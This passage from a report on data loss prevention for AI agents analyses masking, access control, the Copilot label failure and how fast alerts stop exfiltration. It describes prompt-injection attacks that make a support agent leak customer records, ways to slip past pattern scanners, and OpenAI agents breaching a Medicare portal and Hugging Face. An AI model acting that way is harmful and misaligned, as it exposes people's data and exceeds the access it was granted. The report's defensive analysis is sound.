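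The leakage scores are also hard to interpret. Deletion and type labels used the same detector, Presidio, so they missed the same names, yet labels scored 17 points worse in the documents. One likely reason is that the judge's instructions included placeholders among the entities to compare. The scores also describe only the answer. If the shop masks nothing else, the model's provider still receives every original email.

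The study doesn't measure how masking affects search, because the software selected each document by its metadata. The shop could test this on its own search by indexing the same documents with and without masking, running a few hundred real questions against both indexes, and counting how often the right passage appears in the first ten results.

### Can a model reveal what it never received?

Masking retrieved content before the model reads it can protect every later channel with one control. Without it, the shop needs separate scans for replies, tool calls, messages between agents, logs and memory. If the courier's key never enters a prompt, the model can't copy it into any of these, whatever an attacker tells it to do. The shop also doesn't have to recognise the key after the model has spelled it out in words or divided it between two emails.

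Al Masoud and colleagues tested this idea with questions about 20 artificial articles, using two small models. In the baseline, the model received the original text with instructions about what to hide. In their system, a separate model first either replaced the sensitive parts or paraphrased the text. The privacy score is the share of relevant rules that an answer complied with, and completeness is how much of the harmless information the answer included. In the attacks, the user told the model to ignore its instructions and output everything it had received.

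| Method | Privacy | Privacy under attack | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.502 | 0.199 | 0.689 |
| Paraphrasing first | 0.729 | 0.585 | 0.622 |
| Replacing sensitive parts first | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.598 |

Replacement lost about 5 points of privacy under attack, compared with 30 for instructions. Its score was still below 1 because the masking model misses things. The test also checks for specific words, such as a doctor's name, so an answer that reveals the same fact in other words could count as private. This makes the score for paraphrasing in particular less certain. The method needs at least two model calls per question instead of one, and Al Masoud and colleagues consider the added delay acceptable.

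The argument holds only if the data can't reach the model another way. An agent that can't find a card number in the documents may still get it from the order database or the customer's own message. Microsoft's policy, for example, checks the text a user types into a Copilot prompt but can't scan the contents of a file uploaded with it. Masking data when the prompt is assembled closes most of these gaps, because everything the model receives passes through the prompt.

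**The agent may need the masked value.** With masked text, it can't answer questions such as which address the shop has on file. A reversible placeholder helps when the model only has to pass a value on, but not when it has to reason about the value, such as noticing that two addresses refer to the same house. *PII-Bench* (2025) tests a more selective approach, which masks only the personal data not needed to answer the question.

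To adapt masking to what the user needs, the software has to take the question into account, and an attacker may have written the question. "List the card numbers, which I need for an audit" would make the card numbers relevant. Al Masoud and colleagues avoid this by keeping the user's question away from the model that does the masking, so their system can't adapt in this way. As a compromise, the shop could let the host choose from a few fixed task types. A logged-in customer who asked about her address would then get her own address, but no wording of the question would release a card number.

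Some values can come from a database instead of documents. When someone asks Mușetoiu's assistant for a particular applicant's tax number, ordinary code intercepts the question before it reaches the model. The code replies that the assistant has no access to live data and provides a database query that staff can run. The answer takes longer, but it comes from the current record instead of an old ticket.

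**The purpose is still unknown at scan time.** Before indexing, nobody knows who will ask for a passage or why. At query time, the host can identify who is asking but can't tell what the agent will do next. The agent may retrieve Mrs Hill's address to answer her question and then email the depot. Rules that allow her address to go to the courier but not to an unknown recipient can't apply until there is a recipient.

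This objection is the strongest reason not to rely on retrieval scans alone. Before the model reads retrieved content, the shop can mask data that no task needs in the prompt, such as API keys and full card numbers. Addresses and delivery notes have legitimate uses, so the host has to let them through and check them again when the agent tries to send them somewhere.

**Harmless passages can be sensitive together.** The three messages to the depot that together hinted at Mrs Hill's operation could also be three notes in the index. A scanner that reads each note separately may pass all of them, and the model can then infer the operation. Al Masoud and colleagues give this as another reason to mask after the search, when their software can examine the retrieved passages together.

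They also tried replacing the passages with summaries, partly because a summary might bring such facts together where the masking could catch them. Privacy rose from 0.739 to 0.813, but completeness fell from 0.637 to 0.535. Privacy may have risen simply because the summaries contained fewer details, so this is weak evidence that the method catches combinations of facts.

Masked text can also be recovered using information from other sources. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tests an attack that searches background documents for the text behind the masks in biographies, court cases and clinical notes. The attack recovered more of the masked text when the attacker had more background knowledge. For an agent, that background includes everything else in its prompt. The host can scan newly retrieved passages together with the rest of the prompt,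 but the scan can't cover what the recipient of the answer already knows.

### DLP and access control

Access control governs whether a person or program may open a record, and DLP restricts what can be done with the content afterwards. According to Microsoft, Copilot runs every prompt with the permissions of the user who wrote it, so it can use a document only if that user could open it. A DLP policy can then exclude some of those documents. For example, a company may let its finance director read the salary plan but not want Copilot to summarise it.

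Retrieved content needs both access control and masking. If the agent retrieves another customer's order while answering Mrs Hill, masking the card number still exposes what that customer bought, so access control should keep the search from returning the order. Masking still matters when access is allowed, because a clerk who may open an order doesn't need the card number that someone typed into its comment field.

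This is easier to get wrong with agents. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that agents often have broader permissions than any single task requires. The support agent can read every order, so if the host searches with the agent's permissions, every customer indirectly has access to all of them. The host should search with the customer's permissions and filter the records before ranking them. Lahjouji and Colaco note that the ranking scores alone can show whether a particular document is in the index.

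Even when Copilot excludes a labelled item's content from an answer, it may still list the item among the citations. An email with the subject "Redundancies in March" would then reveal a good deal through its subject line alone. But hiding every sign of a document could lead the user to conclude wrongly that it doesn't exist. Microsoft has announced a standard message to notify users when a policy has restricted some content.

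### The Copilot label failure

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, even though they had correctly configured DLP policies to prevent it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a "code issue" let Copilot use items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders don't appear to have been affected.

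| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the problem |
| 3 February | Microsoft issues its advisory and starts to deploy a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft says that the fix is still rolling out |
| 18 February | The case becomes public |
| 19 February | Microsoft is still monitoring the rollout |

The advisory attracted little attention, perhaps because its first version said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages". According to CPO Magazine, the case became widely known when the news site BleepingComputer reported it on 18 February. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* notes that 21 January could be the date of either the update that caused the fault or the first customer reports.

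Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". The emails were the user's own, and Copilot showed them only to that user. Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the content.

Office365ITPros accepts that drafts are less of a concern, since they are personal to the user and nobody else has received them, but replies that "a policy is a policy". This seems right, because companies use this policy precisely for emails that the user is allowed to read, so the user's permission can't show that the policy worked. The setting may not have changed, but for several weeks the policy had no effect on two folders.

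Microsoft's statement suggests that the harm was probably limited, and none of these reports shows that an outsider or an unauthorised colleague received an email. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* describes the fault as unauthorised access that violated privacy rights, which goes further than the known facts. But confidential information could have spread if a user pasted a Copilot summary into a document without realising that it came from a confidential email. Sent messages can also contain other people's words, because a reply often quotes the email it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot had access to such threads. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries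 within organisations.

The failure shows a weakness of relying on a label alone. Because the exclusion was missing, Copilot received the full text of the emails, and no later check caught them. A second scan at prompt assembly, run by different software, could have found the labels or the content. Customers can't easily add this scan inside Microsoft's product, but the shop can add one in its own host.

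Companies can at least test the policies they depend on. Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it after the fix had arrived. Copilot replied that it had found an email but couldn't disclose the content. A company could keep a labelled test email with an invented project name in every folder, including Sent Items and Drafts, and ask about each one daily. It would need similar tests for other content, because the policy doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that the policy would extend to labelled Office files on local devices, which would then need their own test file.

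## How fast data leaves and how late detection comes

An alert lets the first data leave and relies on a person or a program to stop the rest, but the transfer may finish before either reacts. Suppose an injected instruction makes the support agent send the shop's customer records to a stranger. The detection latency is the time from when the first record leaves to when the shop detects the leak, and the response delay is the time from detection until the transfer stops. The alert saves data only if the two add up to less than the time the full transfer would take.

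With N records, a speed of s records a second, a detection latency of L seconds and a response delay of P seconds, the condition is

L + P < N / s

and the number of records lost is the smaller of N and s × (L + P).

In the extreme case, a single API key leaves in one email, so N is 1 and the transfer is complete as soon as the host sends that email.

### Ten thousand records at 100 a second

Suppose the stranger wants 10,000 records and the agent sends 100 a second, each in its own message. The transfer takes 100 seconds. The scanner has a recall of 0.9, and we assume for now that its misses are independent, so each record has a 10% chance of getting through.

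If the host masks every record the scanner finds, the shop loses the 10% the scanner misses, or about 1,000 records. Blocking each flagged message has the same result here because each message contains one record.

If the host ends the session at the first hit, the loss is much smaller. With a recall of r, the chance that the scanner misses exactly k records and finds the next one is (1 − r)^k × r. The average of k is

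(1 − r) / r = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

Nine out of ten attacks get no records, and the average loss is about 0.1 records per attack. These results require an inline scan, which holds back the record that triggers it.

In this example, the transfer of all 10,000 records takes 100 seconds. If an alert reaches an employee after 60 seconds and the employee cuts the connection 15 minutes later, the shop has already lost every record. If software ends the session 5 seconds after the first record leaves, the shop loses about 500.

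The speed matters only for the alerts:

| Records lost at | 1 a second | 100 a second | 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask each hit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| End the session at the first hit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Alert, automatic stop after 5 seconds | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Alert, employee stops it after 16 minutes | 960 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When data leaves at one record a second, slightly less is lost by relying on the employee than by masking. Above 200 records a second, even the automatic stop loses more data than masking.

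Ending the session may be less effective than it looks in this table, because the attacker might be able to start another. If every new session continues where the last one stopped, the scanner eventually checks all 10,000 records and misses about 1,000 of them, as with masking. To prevent this, the host also has to suspend the account or credential the sessions share.

### When the scanner misses a whole format

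In a bulk theft, a scanner that misses the first record will probably miss the rest, because they all come from the same table and leave in the same form. For example, an injected instruction to write every digit as a word would probably hide all the records from a scanner that only matches patterns.

In the most extreme case, the scanner finds every record in 90% of attacks and none in the other 10%, so its average recall is still 0.9. Masking still loses 1,000 records per attack on average, because it loses nothing in nine out of ten attacks and all 10,000 records in the tenth. Ending the session at the first hit now also loses an average of 1,000, because the scanner gets no hits in the tenth attack. The automatic stop loses 500 records in each of the nine attacks and 10,000 in the tenth, an average of 1,450.

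The real situation is probably somewhere in between. In the next table, overall recall stays at 0.9 and speed at 100 records a second, and what changes is the share of attacks that the scanner misses entirely.

| Attacks missed entirely | Mask each hit | End the session at the first hit | Automatic stop after 5 seconds | Employee after 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 500 | 10,000 |
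| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 595 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 500 | 975 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 10,000 |

From the first row to the last, ending the session goes from 10,000 times better than masking to no better, and the automatic stop goes from better than masking to worse. The shop can't determine which row applies from a vendor's recall figure. It would have to test the scanner on whole exports in different formats and count how many pass without a single hit.

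An attacker who can test formats in advance will choose one that the scanner misses. The attack then leaks 10,000 records, whether the scanner is used to mask output, end the session or raise an alert. The host could limit this loss by counting the customer records each session reads, whatever format the agent later puts them in, and ending any session that reads too many. If the counter takes 5 seconds to react, 500 records leak in every row of the table. When the scanner misses 10% of attacks entirely, that is half the average loss with masking. Combining the counter with ending the session at the scanner's first hit reduces the average loss to about 50 records, because only the missed attacks last the full 5 seconds.

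A counter would raise a false alarm on the monthly export to the shop's accountant, and it would miss an attacker who takes one record an hour.

### What false alarms cost each response

Most hits in ordinary traffic are false alarms, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed, and a false alarm does far more harm when it ends a conversation than when it only masks text. This is a reason for the shop not to end the session on every hit, even though doing so has never done worse than masking so far.

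Suppose the agent has 500 conversations a day and sends 20 messages in each, counting emails and other tool calls. If the scanner flags a share f of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that a harmless conversation triggers at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^20

The table uses the two false-positive rates from El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark: 0.2% for canaries, patterns and entities combined, and 6.2% for the language model judge.

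| Daily cost of false alarms | At 0.2% | At 6.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mask each hit | 20 messages with a gap | 620 messages with a gap |
| End the session at the first hit | 20 conversations ended | 361 conversations ended |
| End the session at the third hit | 0.004 conversations ended | 62 conversations ended |
| Alert, one minute per review | 20 minutes of staff time | 10 hours of staff time |

Ending the session at the judge's first hit would cut off 72% of harmless conversations, which no shop would accept. Using the simpler methods instead would cut off about 4%, which may still be too many.

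If the host masks the first two hits and ends the session only at the third, the simpler methods would wrongly end far fewer conversations, about one every seven months. The shop would lose an average of 0.33 records per attack, instead of 0.11 when the session ends at the first hit, provided that the misses are independent. When the scanner misses a whole format, it doesn't register even a first hit, so waiting for the third adds almost no further loss.

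False alarms can be correlated too. If a customer's parcel number passes the Luhn check and the agent repeats it in every message, the third false alarm comes soon after the first. The host can avoid this by counting distinct values instead of hits. A theft of 10,000 card numbers would still reach three distinct values almost immediately.

### How fast an agent can send data

The shop can replace the assumed speed of 100 records a second with a limit it calculates for its own agent. At the 80 tokens a second used for streamed replies, the support agent generates about 320 characters a second. A customer's name, email address and card number take up perhaps 64 characters, so the agent can write out five records a second, or 10,000 in 33 minutes. If an employee stops the agent after 16 minutes, 4,800 records have already leaked, so the alert saves about half.

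Twenty agents working in parallel would reach 100 records a second. Ending one agent's session would stop only a twentieth of that flow, which is another reason to suspend the shared credential.

If the agent can attach a file, the model's writing speed no longer limits how fast data leaves. The model only has to generate the file name and the recipient, and the email tool sends all 10,000 records at once. An alert raised after the email is sent comes too late to stop this, so the shop has to scan attachments before they go out or block the agent from sending them.

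The shop can also slow the agent down. To lose at most 100 records in the 960 seconds before an employee acts, the shop would have to limit each session to one customer record every 9.6 seconds, or 375 an hour. A conversation with one customer needs fewer than that. The limit would also have to apply across sessions, because an attacker could otherwise get around it by opening twenty of them.

These calculations start when the first record leaves, whereas figures about the speed of AI-assisted attacks often measure an earlier stage. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November 2026 that the time between the detection of a software vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That is the time a defender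 has to repair the flaw. It does not indicate how long an attacker, once inside, will take to copy the data, which may be days or less than a second.

An alarm triggered when an agent accesses data can prevent more loss than one triggered when it sends the data. If a support agent reads a thousand customer records before sending any, a counter on reads can raise an alarm before a scan of outgoing messages has anything to check.

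### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a real statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from documents that the Australian government tabled on 23 November. Times are for eastern Australia, so the access on 19 June was on 18 June in the United States.

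| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | 88 |

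The 84-day figure in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email, which adds a day.

Detection took about 54 days. An alert that late could save some of 10,000 records only if they left no faster than one every eight minutes. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of continuing access, so there was probably no ongoing leak for an alert to stop.

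For the next 34 days, until the agency took the portal offline, anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. OpenAI spent 29 of those days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. The agency took the other five or so. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and a minister said that this inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and didn't begin to check whether the flaw existed until after the weekend.

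OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, personal information or credentials, and the agency rated the incident as low in impact. But the timeline gives no reason to think OpenAI would have detected the breach sooner if the files had been more sensitive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that it was reviewing training incidents because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Without that second breach, the first might have gone unnoticed for longer.

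OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they interact with the internet in a way they shouldn't. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI will also notify the affected organisation before it fully understands what happened.

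A notice within 48 hours is much better than one after 83 days, but it would still be far too late for a transfer that takes 100 seconds. The alarm can only protect data in transit if it also stops the agent quickly. Its advantage over a content scanner is that it reacts to where the agent goes, so it doesn't have to recognise a table of health statistics as sensitive.

Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case, including one to require companies to report such incidents within a fixed time. The deadline is still unclear, and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) notes that the government's statement also didn't define when a model counts as out of control. A deadline would shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when the company hadn't yet detected the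 incident. A short deadline could even make companies less eager to look for incidents, which may be why the government expects to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, noticed its own breach much sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* says that Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who the attacker was. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on the incident on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

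Detection thus took at most five days for the victim and nine for OpenAI, compared with 54 days in the Medicare case. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers.

Unlike the 100-second transfer in the model, this attack lasted long enough for a person to interrupt it. Someone who responded within 16 minutes of the start would have had more than a day left. The amount of data saved would have depended on when the agents copied it. If they spent two days getting in and copied everything in the last minute, only an alarm on the earlier steps would have come in time.

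Delays aren't limited to attacks, either. Microsoft's advisory on the Copilot label failure came 13 days after the first customer reports.

### How quickly companies respond

The model's 15-minute response time may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) summarises a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, which found that organisations take an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets. At 100 records a second, a thief could take 21.6 million records in that time. A set of 10,000 records would last 2.5 days only if the thief took no more than one every 22 seconds.

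Revoking a credential takes so long partly because other services depend on it. If the support agent and the shop's checkout use the same database password, cancelling it stops sales as well as the theft, so employees will want to arrange a replacement first. If each agent had its own credential, they could cancel the stolen one immediately.

Separate credentials would also make incidents easier to investigate. In the same survey, 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions, and 53% of engineers recorded agents' actions under their own identities. An investigator reading those logs can't tell whether the engineer or the agent exported a customer table, and may suspend the wrong one.

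Other surveys suggest that few organisations stop agents automatically. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance for the vendor Token Security. When an agent exceeds its permitted scope, 38% of respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry and 11% block the action automatically. Approval protects data as well as a block does if the action waits for it, because a slow response then delays the work instead of losing the data. A log entry doesn't stop the action, and it serves as an alert only if someone reads it.

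Netskope (2026), another vendor, found that 73% of the organisations it surveyed had AI tools and 7% had controls that enforce security policy in real time. All these companies sell products that would close the gaps they report, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The Medicare case at least makes long delays believable, since it involved a leading AI company and a government agency with a round-the-clock security centre.

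The most direct evidence on prevention comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of October 2026, in which DLP stopped the worst incident in time for 16% of respondents that had a data loss. IT Brew describes the figure as 16% of reported detections, which is a different measure. If a company's DLP stops 1,000 small leaks in a year and misses one large one, it has blocked 99.9% of the leaks it detected, but it counts as a failure in the survey because the figure covers only each respondent's worst incident.

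IT Brew also reports that DLP users caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left. In the remaining half or so, presumably another control stopped the loss or someone discovered it by other means. According to the survey's report, companies mostly use DLP as a "post-event forensics tool". The survey's sponsor has an interest in this conclusion, but companies that run their scanners in alert mode would get the same result even with excellent scanners. The survey also found that business pressure and false positives limit enforcement, which suggests that many companies could block more but choose not to.

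Data loss prevention tools often fall short even for investigating leaks after the fact. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report on the sensitive data their organisation had sent to generative AI tools.

### What alerts do better

Alerts come too late to stop the fastest thefts, but they can catch some slow ones that blocking and masking miss. For example, an injected instruction might make a support agent send out 20 customer records an hour, one per message, across many conversations. A scanner that judges each message separately would flag only an occasional one, and each flag would look like a false alarm.

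The shop can detect the theft by counting alerts per hour. With 10,000 messages a day and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, it gets about 0.83 false alarms an hour. If these occur at random, six or more would fall in the same hour about once every six months. A theft of 20 records an hour, detected with a recall of 0.9, adds 18 alerts an hour, so the count reaches six after about 20 minutes. If an employee then takes 15 minutes to stop the agent, the shop loses about a dozen records. Without the alert, all 10,000 records could have been stolen in three weeks.

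AWS's advice to set an alarm for high detection rates relies on such patterns. The host can also count masked and blocked messages, so the shop can notice the pattern without letting data out. The alarm threshold would have to vary with the time of day, because customers write more at some hours than at others.

Logs also let the shop search for problems it didn't know about at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records, and it has since extended its review to agent tests going back to November 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and told the parliamentary committee that it had found none. A shop can't do this if its scanner blocks messages and keeps no record. If the shop learns in September that a web page contains an injection, it can find out which sessions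 read the page in June, but only if it still has the logs.

Alerts don't interrupt anyone's work, so they are useful for data that the scanner often gets wrong. Masking part of a delivery address by mistake could send a parcel astray, whereas a false alert takes a reviewer a minute to dismiss, without the customer noticing.

An alert doesn't lead to a response until someone reads it. *The cost of false positives in DSPM* (Cohen, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 73% of respondents named false positives as their leading challenge. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI DLP Alerts* recommends assigning an owner and a schedule for reviews, because alerts otherwise accumulate and real exfiltration goes unnoticed. The shop can respond faster to the worst cases by sending alerts that match its own API key to whoever is on duty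 and leaving alerts about possible names for a daily review.

Alerts are also useful for testing a rule before enforcing it. In two weeks, the shop's agent would send 140,000 messages, and at a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the scanner would wrongly flag about 280. An employee could review all of them in under five hours. If most were parcel numbers from one email template, the shop could exclude that field and then switch the rule to masking.

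During such a trial, every real leak gets through. The shop can avoid most of this risk by running the new rule on last month's stored messages, which exposes no new data. It can block exact matches with its own keys from the first day, because those hardly need a trial.
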